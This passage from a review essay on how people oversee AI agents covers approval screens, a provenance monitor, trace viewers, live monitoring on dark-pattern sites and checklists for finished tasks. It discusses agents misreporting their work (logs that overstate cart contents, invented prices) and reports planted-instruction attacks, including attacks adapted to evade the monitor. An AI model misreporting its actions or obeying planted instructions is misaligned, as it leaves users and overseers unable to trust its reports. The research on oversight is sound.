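Comprehension scores rose along with the hit rate, which suggests that people refused more unsafe requests partly because they understood more of them. Between the log and the ledger, the adjusted gain in comprehension was 5.1 points, again with an interval that includes zero (−4.1 to 14.8). The paper doesn't report how many participants understood a violation and approved it anyway.

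People's confidence also matched their performance better with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. The scores fell from 0.210 with the short prompt to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. This is encouraging because easier checking can also mislead people. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that the checklist interface of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raised confidence more than accuracy.

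Participants took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log. The interval for that difference only just excludes zero (0.1 to 11.0 seconds), and the study had many outcomes and no registered plan, so the result is too uncertain to rely on. Both screens took about twice as long as the short prompt, and participants found them considerably harder to use. At the study's median times, a task with 30 approval requests would take 17 minutes of reading with the ledger and eight with the short prompt.

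Few users are likely to spend those 17 minutes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Hossain and colleagues intend their ledger to appear only before consequential actions, which would get it more of the user's attention than showing it before every step.

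### Where the ledger made no difference

The ledger did not help with violations that arose from a chain of dependent steps. For example, an agent might copy restricted data into one file, merge that file into a second, and attach a summary of the second to an email. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to convey a chain this long, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

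That is plausible, but people did not do especially badly on these requests, approving 23% of them with either screen. They approved 44% of the other cumulative violations (22 of 50) with the log and 30% (15 of 50) with the ledger. People using the log therefore did best on the cases that should have been hardest. The particular scenarios may explain this, since there can only have been a few of them. With 30 decisions per screen, the study could also easily have missed a real difference of 10 or even 20 points. The ledger's lack of benefit here is weak evidence that it fails on longer chains, but it is a reason to test them properly.

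People let through 10 of 40 local violations with the log and 7 of 40 with the ledger, or roughly one in five overall. Showing the history cannot fix these mistakes, because the user's restriction was already on the screen and people didn't have to piece anything together.

### The monitor that would write the statement

Everyone in the ledger group saw a correct statement of the consequence. In a real product, software would have to work out that statement for each request, and any mistakes it made would appear in the prompt people read.

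Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this. A recorder captures the agent's actual calls to its tools and their effects. A tracker then keeps a family tree of files. When the agent reads items $z_1$ to $z_k$ and writes a new file $z'$, the new file inherits the ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of everything that went into it:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

In the invoice case, report.csv has the raw invoice rows as an ancestor, and still does if the agent renames or copies the file. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's instruction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or unknown. Hossain and colleagues use a separate "unknown" verdict for cases where part of the history is missing, so that the monitor never treats missing evidence as a sign of safety.

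The monitor has to check how the agent derived a file as well as where the data came from, because even a legitimate file of summary totals comes from the raw rows that the agent added up. This check is easy to state for invoices but would be harder for an instruction like "don't share anything embarrassing".

The researchers tested the monitor without human participants, on 120 checkpoints with a violation and 120 without. They scripted the checkpoints from 24 attack scenarios and a harmless version of each, none of which they had used in development. The monitor raised an alert on 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" on six and missed seven. It caught a larger share of local violations (38 of 40) than of cumulative ones (69 of 80). It also raised false alerts on five of the harmless checkpoints.

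They then removed parts of the monitor or made its work harder.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations found, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without the links between files | 48 | 6 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| Without the user's instruction | 30 | 15 |
| Complete, facing attacks adapted to evade it | 60 | 5 |
| Complete, with some events unrecorded | 51 | 8 |

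Without the user's instruction, the monitor found fewer than half as many cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alerts. People may differ from software here, but the result gives more reason to suspect that the instruction accounts for much of the improvement from the detailed prompt to the log.

In the row with unrecorded events, the monitor found only 64% of cumulative violations. This row is probably the closest to ordinary computing, where an agent works across programs from different companies and no single recorder captures everything.

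The ledger's advantage could disappear if the monitor misses violations. With correct statements, people approved 27.5% of the cumulative violations, against about 36% with the log. If the monitor missed 11 in 80, as it did under good conditions, and people approved those as readily as benign requests, the overall rate would be about 35%, nearly the same as with the log. This assumption is pessimistic, because the ledger still lists the history and a careful reader might catch what the monitor missed. But a reader who relies on the statement has less reason to look. Hossain and colleagues recognize this danger of automation bias and call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong or incomplete statements.

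The monitor can also block actions without asking a person. A separate test used two small language models as agents under attack. When every action went ahead, as it would with a user who approves everything, Llama-3.1-8B carried out an unauthorized action in 52 of 120 attacked runs, and Qwen3-8B in 58. When the monitor blocked everything it judged a violation or could not judge, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer tasks in 120 harmless runs. When some events were not recorded, blocking the cases the monitor could not judge cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

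These results raise the question of what the human reviewer adds. On its 240 checkpoints the monitor had a d′ of about 3.0, far above the 1.77 of people using the ledger. The two judged different sets of requests, and the monitor had complete records and instructions that its designers knew how to formalize. Still, where those conditions hold, it seems wasteful to show a person the monitor's evidence, withhold its verdict, and let the person approve a quarter of the violations. Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations and send unknown cases to the user with a note of what evidence is missing. Nobody has yet tested how well people judge those remaining cases, which may be the hardest.

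### AgentTrace: finding out afterwards what the agent did

The ledger helps the user decide whether to approve a single pending action. But many agents take most of their actions without asking, so the user has to work out how the steps connect after the task is over. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) designed an interface called AgentTrace for this situation.

The researchers first interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs commands and edits files on the user's own computer. People can extend it with third-party add-ons called skills. Twelve interviewees knew a skill might be risky but could not say concretely what one could do. Some had expected the agent to stop and ask far more often than it does. Many doubted they could tell afterwards what it had changed, or that uninstalling it would undo the changes. The interviewees wanted warnings beforehand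 and a way to reconstruct events afterwards.

AgentTrace has five linked views. A timeline groups low-level operations into readable steps. A second view collects everything the agent touched, such as files, passwords and network connections. A third shows the authority behind each step, including whether the user had approved it and whether a skill was involved. A fourth traces each step to its trigger, which might be the user's request, a skill's setup instructions or text on a web page. The fifth lists changes that remain after the task ends, such as installed software or a program still running in the background.

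Twelve people inspected three finished tasks. In one, an agent got a Python project running as the user had asked, but also edited .bashrc, a settings file that affects every terminal session the user opens. In another, the agent completed its job but left behind an open network port and a background process. Each person reviewed every task twice, once with AgentTrace and once with a chat-style summary and a simplified log, in varying order.

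| | Summary and simple log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions right | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Cleanup plan, score out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the summary and log, people noticed obvious operations such as installing a package but tended to miss the edited settings file, the open port and the lingering process. They knew the task had succeeded but had little idea what else had happened, so their cleanup plans were vague, such as uninstalling the agent. With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific file or process to undo.

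The detection rate rose from 42% to 76%, but the comparison likely overstates the gain to expect in everyday use. Peng and Li told participants that their job included working out what might be risky. AgentTrace also differed from the simplified log in content as well as layout, and its design allows for highlighting risky steps, such as writing outside the project folder. If the prototype highlighted the planted actions, people could have found them by looking for the marks. Hossain and colleagues avoided the last two problems by giving the log and the ledger identical facts and leaving out any verdict.

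The scores need some caution because everyone saw each task twice and could remember on the second viewing what they had found on the first. Varying the order spreads this effect over both interfaces but doesn't remove it. The statistics also look too strong for 12 people. For the number of risky actions found, Peng and Li report W = 66 and p = .005, but if W comes from the usual signed-rank test for paired scores, the p-value should be about .03. That still favors AgentTrace, but less strongly.

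AgentTrace was a mockup with prepared traces, so its evaluation, like the ledger's, assumes that software can sort and label the agent's steps correctly. The view that links each step to its trigger would be the most useful against planted instructions, because it could show that a web page, not the user, had prompted an action. Some participants found this view the least intuitive of the five.

Peng and Li did not count how often people flagged harmless actions, so d′ and c cannot be calculated. Participants who found AgentTrace's detail alarming may have flagged more actions of every kind, harmless ones included. In the experiment with the four approval screens, the hit rate improved mostly because people were more willing to refuse, and the same could be true here.

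## Watching an agent while it works

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent until the user answers. In a live view, the agent keeps going unless the user steps in, so doing nothing amounts to approval. But the user can interrupt at any point, including before actions for which the designers didn't think to add a prompt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts pausing and taking over among the most practical forms of oversight during a run, because they keep the user's corrections from falling behind a changing environment. Such oversight only works if users can keep up with what the agent is doing.

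### Four croissants in the cart

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 employees of a technology company to design how an agent should behave on a coffee chain's website. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype and watch it work on the real site, logged in to an account with payment details. A chat panel next to the page could show each action's name and description, along with the agent's reasoning. The tool could also mark a button for five seconds before the agent pressed it. Participants chose how much of this to switch on.

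Many participants failed to follow what the agent did, even though they watched it closely. One did not realize that it had added four croissants to the cart. Another expected one item at checkout and found four. Half of the participants could not accurately recall what the agent had done, and half lost track of whether it was running, stuck, stopped or waiting for them.

The participant in the croissant example had switched off both the marks on the page and the action messages in the chat to avoid being overloaded, which makes the example less damning. Trying this was reasonable, since another participant who began by showing everything found it "way too much text".

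With more switched on, people had to read the chat and watch the page at the same time, and seven of them found this hard. One stopped reading the chat and watched only the page. Seven kept pausing the agent so that they could read at their own pace. Following only one source is risky because the two can disagree. When one participant asked for a large latte, the agent put a medium in the cart while its reasoning recorded a large, so anyone who followed only the chat would have thought the order was right.

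The study can't provide a detection rate because Liang and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many people caught each one. They treat their findings as hypotheses for controlled studies to test. The participants were designing and debugging an agent as well as ordering coffee, so they had more to do than a customer would, but also more reason to look for faults.

Five seconds is a short warning. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and the median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. A designer could hold each mark for longer, but on a task of 60 steps, five seconds per step already adds five minutes, and 16 seconds per step would add 16 minutes. Some actions would also finish before anyone could react, as when the coding agent deleted a company's production database.

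A user who has to watch every step saves some clicking but not much time. One of the software practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues thought that following an agent too closely defeats its purpose and turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and Passi could treat live monitoring as optional because they delegated fairly small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. These sessions were short, so the findings leave out the added strain of fatigue.

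### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* gets closer to measuring what people notice, because the researchers knew what was wrong with every page. They built 16 websites resembling well-known shops, social networks and video services, and put one dark pattern in each. A dark pattern is a design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data.

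The researchers first ran six agents through the 16 tasks without supervision. Operator did best, avoiding the manipulation on 11 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general-purpose models that the researchers connected to a browser, each avoided it on ten sites and fell for it on six.

Much of the avoidance was accidental. GPT-4o got past a page with emotionally manipulative language by picking the first reasonably priced item, and its reasoning did not mention the language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, noticed that a duplicate item had appeared in the cart and went to the checkout anyway. These systems are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the way people watched them is more likely to still apply.

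In the second part, 22 people did half the tasks alone and oversaw a recording of Operator on the other half. One panel showed the agent's plan as text and the other showed its actions on the page. Participants could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. They did not know the study was about dark patterns.

The table shows the share of cases in which people avoided the manipulation. The last three rows combine the tasks, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

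| | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings that share data | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems to be required | 40% | 25% |
| These five tasks together | 33% | 53% |
| The other 11 tasks | 90% | 98% |
| All 16 tasks | 72% | 84% |

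Oversight seems to have helped people avoid manipulations. They avoided 127 of 176 when working alone and 148 of 176 when overseeing Operator. Treating every case as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 3 to 20 percentage points for the gain. The paper counts 14 of the 16 tasks as better with oversight, but its own figures show higher avoidance in only ten. Avoidance was lower in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation either way.

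It is less clear how much of the gain came from the people overseeing the agent. Of the 21 additional manipulations avoided, ten were on the 11 sites that Operator had handled without help in the first part. If the recordings showed the same behavior, overseers on those sites only had to leave the agent alone.

The first five rows are the tasks on which Operator had stopped to ask a question, so people had a decision to make. They avoided 29 of 55 manipulations as overseers and 18 of 55 when working alone. That is a real improvement if it holds up, but it may be due more to the agent's questions than to the live view. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, but between requests they tended to accept what it did without much thought.

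The registration task went the other way. 3 of 12 people avoided it as overseers and 4 of 10 alone, a difference too small to mean anything. Many participants could see the registration step clearly but took it for normal practice. One explained that some websites require a login before you can post, so a clearer view of the agent would not have changed that person's mind.

The scoring also favored caution. Participants mostly intervened when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and they often ended the task there. This protected them from manipulations they had not identified. Ending the task is sensible on a deceptive website. Because every site in the study was deceptive, no intervention could count as a false alarm, so d′ can't be calculated.

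### Attentional tunneling

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed a dark pattern. They said they had not in 66% of cases when overseeing Operator and 59% when working alone. Each condition had about 176 answers, so the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Participants avoided more manipulations when overseeing Operator, but there is no sign that they noticed more.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* attributes this to attentional tunneling, in which people focus on the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, and so missed the manipulative claims attached to other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website, noticed that the bags might be a smaller size, and said they would not have chosen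 them.

Another possible explanation for the awareness figures is that overseers had less to notice when Operator went straight past a manipulative element. The interviews are better evidence of tunneling than the percentages, because people described overlooking things they could have seen.

Tunneling is a problem because the evidence against an action is often somewhere off the agent's path. An agent searches, clicks a product and adds it to the cart whether it has picked the right trash bags or the wrong ones. The user would have to look at the other products, or at the small print about size, to notice a mistake. People doing their own shopping look at these things in order to choose, but someone watching an agent doesn't have to choose and can easily skip them.

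The layout probably makes this worse. Eight participants described switching between the text and the page, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent was doing what it did, and while they were guessing they were not examining the page. One saw the agent choose a product and assumed, without any way to check, that it was the cheapest.

Participants on the coffee website had the same trouble with two panels, which makes the explanation more credible. But neither study compared layouts, so neither shows that a single panel would have been better. One proposal in the dark-pattern study is to show the agent's reasoning and actions directly on the web page, with highlights and a compact status line. That should reduce the switching, but it might also narrow people's attention further, since a highlight around the agent's chosen button draws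 the eye to where they were already looking. Highlighting things the agent ignored, such as a pre-ticked box or a second item in the cart, seems more promising, though the software would first have to recognize them.

### Fewer bad actions or better correction

Many of the same researchers followed this up with a larger study in a live web environment. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the work is divided between user and agent (delegation structure) and how closely the user is involved (engagement level). Some were plan-based rather than relying on the user to deal with actions one at a time.

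The strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well they corrected the actions they could see. The agent took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but users' success at intervening during the run did not improve as much.

These two effects are easy to confuse, because both reduce the total amount of harm. Suppose that $p$ is the probability that a problematic action occurs during a task, and $q$ is the probability that the user corrects it once it is visible. If every such action becomes visible at some point, then

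$$P(\text{harm}) = p\,(1 - q)$$

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the two probabilities combine.

| | Problem occurs ($p$) | User corrects it ($q$) | Harmful outcomes in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Strategy B | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Strategy C | 20% | 40% | 12 |

Strategy B leads to half as much harm as strategy A, but its users are no better at catching problems. Strategy C also leads to less harm than A, even though its users are worse at catching problems. A company that counted only harmful outcomes would wrongly conclude that B and C had made its users better overseers.

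Which probability changed may not matter to someone who just wants fewer harmful outcomes, but it matters a great deal once conditions change. If attackers plant instructions that get past the planning stage, and $p$ goes back up to 40%, strategy C produces 24 harmful outcomes in 100 tasks, more than strategy A did. Strategy C protected users by keeping problems rare, and users can't make up for the loss of that protection.

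Plan review can lower the correction rate without making users less observant, because it removes the problems that show up in a plan, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. Suppose 40 tasks in 100 would go wrong, 20 in obvious ways that users correct 70% of the time and 20 in subtle ways that they correct 30% of the time. Overall, users would correct half of the problems. If planning prevented all 20 obvious problems, the correction rate would drop to 30%.

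A strategy that prevents more problems also leaves fewer of them on which to measure correction. A correction rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points when based on 40 problems, and about 22 when based on 20. So a study could find a clear difference in how often problems occur but miss a moderate difference in how well people correct them. The result from Chen and colleagues therefore does not establish that planning leaves noticing unchanged, though it does undercut the assumption that a design with fewer bad outcomes must have more observant users.

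Their interviews suggest why correction is hard to improve. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether a risky moment seemed at the time to need their judgment. Liang and colleagues similarly found that most participants used the stop or pause button at some point, but usually after they had realized that the agent had hit an error and wanted to read what had led to it. Only one participant used pause and resume to steer the agent toward better actions.

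More involvement is therefore not enough by itself, as Chen and colleagues conclude. None of their four strategies got the best ratings on every subjective measure either. The clearest differences were in how much people trusted the agent, and those differences depended on the context.

### Approving the plan before the run

Reviewing a plan has an advantage over watching a run because the user can read the plan at any speed and compare it with the request before the agent does anything. If the airport assistant in Yan's experiment had listed "buy a lounge pass" among the day's steps, the user could have deleted the line, and the question wouldn't have come up while they were busy with something else. A plan also exposes misunderstandings early. Someone who asked for museum tickets and sees the wrong date can correct it with a few keystrokes.

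This fits the lower rate of problematic actions with plan-based strategies. It may also be the kind of oversight that takes the least effort, since users can read the plan carefully once instead of checking a changing screen dozens of times.

However, a plan can only contain what the agent knows when it writes it. In the invoice case, the plan would have read something like "reconcile the invoices, then send the auditor a summary", and that would have been what the agent intended at the time. The agent found the planted instruction later, when it opened the vendor's note. Similarly, a plan to subscribe to a video channel would not mention a pre-ticked advertising box, because the agent had not yet seen the page. The four croissants might have come from a plan to order one, if the agent pressed the button too many times.

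Data & Society (2026) calls the underlying problem the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can make mistakes when turning a goal into a plan, for example by misreading what the user wants. It can also fail when turning the plan into actions, if it loses context or a website behaves unexpectedly. Approving the plan checks only the first step, so users have to catch errors in the second through the live view, the confirmation prompts or a review afterwards.

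The agent may also not keep to the arrangement. One participant on the coffee website had built a planning step into the agent's workflow and found, by comparing the workflow with the chat, that the agent had skipped it. A user who had approved a plan and then stopped watching would miss this kind of departure. Approving a plan might even make people watch less, because they assume the important decisions have already been made, but this is a guess.

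The natural compromise is to approve the plan and then check the agent's work at a few points during the run. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because an early mistake can spread and force them to start again. But if the checkpoints are fixed, the agent may do something dangerous between two of them.

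Mittal and colleagues propose tying interruptions to the user's "mandate", meaning the user's expectations about how the agent should carry out the task. The user would oversee changes to those expectations as they arise instead of approving each action. For example, the agent could buy one croissant without interrupting the user but would have to ask before buying four. This would prompt the user when a decision is needed, and people in the live-view studies often had no such prompt. But the software must recognize that buying four croissants departs from the mandate. An agent that presses the button four times by mistake, and registers only one order, will not detect any reason to ask.

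## Checking a finished task from its step list, summary or checklist

If an agent orders four croissants but registers only one, it won't ask the user about the other three, so the user's last chance to find them is to check the work afterwards. In the first of three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published in February 2026, eight of the twelve participants wanted to check afterwards anyway, leaving Magentic-UI running while they did something else.

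Researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington ran three studies of how well people find mistakes in this kind of review. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The first study used Magentic-UI's existing step list. The second compared three shorter formats, and the third tested a new interface that added a checklist to the step list.

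### Three tasks at once with the ordinary step list

In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart, save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. People could edit the plan, take over the browser and ask for changes, so a wrong result meant that both the agent and the person overseeing it had failed.

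When the agent in Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) completes a step of its plan, the interface hides the individual actions behind a summary to avoid overwhelming the user. Someone who comes back to a finished task therefore sees the summaries first and has to open them to find a particular click or line of reasoning.

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe files and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues graded generously, accepting four other recipe files even though they differed from the expected list, and treating the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else.

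The one wrong pizza order was the case in which the log had the wrong item count. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it instead of checking the cart.

The aquarium task went wrong most often because the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. This happened to six people. Only three of them noticed, and even they did not reach the correct answer. An invented price is hard to spot in a finished answer because it is only one part of a total. If the estimate is $5 too low for one child, the savings over four visits come out $20 too low, which is too small a difference to make the total look odd.

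The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two of the twelve participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers did not count this and some other default choices as errors, but a family from Washington would have wanted to know about it.

Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, although the participants could inspect everything the agent had done. This count doesn't give an overall detection rate, because it leaves out mistakes that people noticed and fixed along the way. The youth ticket is the exception, but three out of six is too few to generalize from.

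One reason is that inspecting everything is tedious. Nine participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were long-winded or repetitive. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need in order to verify the answer. An average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. The rest were things like loading a homepage, scrolling or following a search that led nowhere.

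Many participants avoided reading everything. Four focused on the final result, and four looked further only if something in the output seemed wrong. This approach catches an obviously absurd answer, but not a plausible total that includes a guessed ticket price.

The participants still liked the system. Mozannar and colleagues describe what appear to be the same twelve sessions, since the tasks and some of the quotations match. They report a score of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and three quarters of the participants agreed that Magentic-UI was easy to use. Like the feeling of control in Yan's experiment, these ratings did not show that people were missing errors.

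### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to condense the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that linked to the matching screenshots. A checklist had ticks next to the conditions for a correct answer and listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

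Eight of the twelve participants had been in the first study. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The full step list was available next to each format. Everyone saw three tasks per format, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer.

The counts in this table come from the published percentages by arithmetic.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Checklist |
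|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right answers accepted | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Times people consulted the full step list | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The checklist did best, but each format was tested on different tasks, and some wrong answers were easier to doubt than others. One of the checklist's two wrong answers was that no gyms near a Manhattan park met the user's criteria, which many people would find suspicious. One of the flowchart's was a link to a set of dog genome files, which looks fine unless you know which version was current in May 2020. With only two wrong answers per format, a difference like this could explain the whole gap between formats.

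The scoring also differed slightly between formats. People could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct on tasks where they considered it a valid reading. This response counted as catching the error for both wrong answers shown with the cited summary, but for only one of those shown with the flowchart and one of those shown with the checklist.

The checklist's lead over the flowchart could also be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the lead, which assumes every judgment is independent, runs from −2 to 54 percentage points. The study was exploratory, and its ranking of the formats is best read as a suggestion for what to test next.

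People also spent over two minutes longer per task with the checklist than with either of the other formats, and they turned to the full step list twice as often as with the flowchart. Some found the checklist disjointed. One complained that its context was "very torn apart", and another had trouble fitting the separate items into a decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wonder whether this discomfort helped by making people think harder. If so, the checklist did well partly because it was a poor substitute for the step list, so people went back to check the steps themselves.

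Participants ranked the full step list last on average in overall preference, behind all three condensed formats. But it came first when eight of them ranked the formats by how well each would help them check an answer. It seems they knew the details mattered but still wanted something shorter.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the twelve participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One said they could have followed a similar process themselves. Another found it logical that the agent had started with the relevant website and its directory of people.

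This reasoning is partly right, because a sensible method does make a right answer more likely. A missing step is also a good reason to reject an answer. One task asked for Yellowstone hikes recommended by at least three people with kids. A participant correctly rejected a result because the agent hadn't read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children.

But an agent can choose sensible steps and carry one of them out badly. A box marked "check the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read the reviews properly or misread half of them. The weight that a reasonable process deserves depends on how often wrong answers also come from processes that look reasonable:

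$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reasonable})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reasonable})} = \frac{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

As an invented example, suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%, while an unreasonable-looking one raises the chance that it is wrong from 50% to 80%. So an unreasonable-looking process is a useful warning, but participants who relied on a reasonable-looking one gave it far too much weight.

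This would explain why the flowchart, which shows little except the process, had the lowest detection rate. One participant said it would reveal an error only if an overall assumption was wrong. Because the tasks differed, it is impossible to be sure of this explanation.

The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. One person accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots contained the kind of information they would have used to decide. When a claim came with more than one screenshot, several others did not open them all.

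The effect also appears outside agent tasks. In a question-answering experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. They judged more of the answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation of the answer. Of the answers they judged correct after seeing the reasoning, 41.9% were wrong, though that figure partly reflects how many wrong answers the researchers included. Misplaced trust was lowest when people saw the case both for and against an answer.

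A run's duration can be more informative than its outline. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI without users on a large set of web tasks. The median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237 seconds, probably because a struggling agent tries several approaches. An unusually long run is therefore worth checking more closely, even if its steps look sensible.

### When a diagram helps

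A graph of an agent's steps can help people find errors that are visible in the graph. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into graphs that show which data went into each step and where the results went. Twenty regular users of agents each reviewed two or three runs, all of which contained an error. They always had the chat, the progress updates and the output, and in some reviews they also had the graph. They recognized that the task had gone wrong in 7 of 23 reviews without the graph and in 15 of 23 with it.

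| What went wrong | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a third list of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent took a fictional place on a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

One participant spotted the missing list of books because the graph had two branches instead of three. The graph gave no sign that the place was fictional, because a flowchart hides mistakes in which the agent does the right step but gets the content wrong.

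In the first two rows, the agent followed the prompt, and the prompt was at fault. In total, people caught 10 of 11 faulty prompts with the graph and 5 of 12 without it. They caught 5 of 12 agent errors with the graph and 2 of 11 without it. The graph may have helped with both, but the evidence is much stronger for faulty prompts. Every run contained an error, so the study can't show whether the graph made people better at spotting errors or only more suspicious.

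How people checked seems to have mattered as much as what they saw. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 reviews. One of them saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the results sheet, and assumed the task had worked. People who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 reviews. Wu and colleagues did not assign people a way of checking, so part of this difference may be that careful people both compare more and notice more.

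### The checklist and the step list compared

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues directly compared the ordinary step list, with its screenshots, to an interface that combined the step list with the checklist. In the combined interface, clicking on a requirement scrolled to the relevant action and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had completed it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. The interface also highlighted relevant passages and linked to the original websites.

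Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface, and the researchers balanced the order and the assignment of tasks. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. In one task, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to a Philadelphia museum, but the correct figure was $265.

People judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the checklist and 72.9% with the step list, a difference of two judgments out of the 48 made with each interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not list how many wrong answers people caught, but the counts can be calculated from their published averages.

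| Reconstructed by arithmetic | Step list | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers refused | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The reconstruction works because the paper gives the average confidence for each of these outcomes as well as for all judgments together. For the step list, the counts reproduce the overall average of 4.17:

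$$\frac{13(3.54) + 11(3.64) + 2(1.50) + 22(5.05)}{48} \approx 4.17$$

The same check works for the checklist and the average times. So the detection rate was 54% with both interfaces, and accuracy rose slightly only because users rejected fewer correct answers.

This gain depends entirely on two refusals, although it looks large on the signal detection measure d′, which rises from about 1.4 with the step list to 2.2 with the checklist (with the usual correction for rates of zero). The people who refused had an average confidence of only 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If they had guessed the other way, the two interfaces would have had identical results.

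Although the counts were equal, the checklist could still substantially improve or worsen detection. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates is about 28 percentage points in either direction.

The checklist may have saved time. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 with the step list. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say people found errors faster with the checklist (g = −0.65, the difference in standard deviations), but the 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. Other studies make a gain in speed more believable. *An Interface for Observing and Steering Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) reports that a new display let people find key elements of a trace 38% faster. HANSEL, an interface that reopens the web pages an agent relied on with the agent's filters and searches still in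 place, cut the average time for a correct answer from 168 to 130 seconds.

### Five minutes and an open browser

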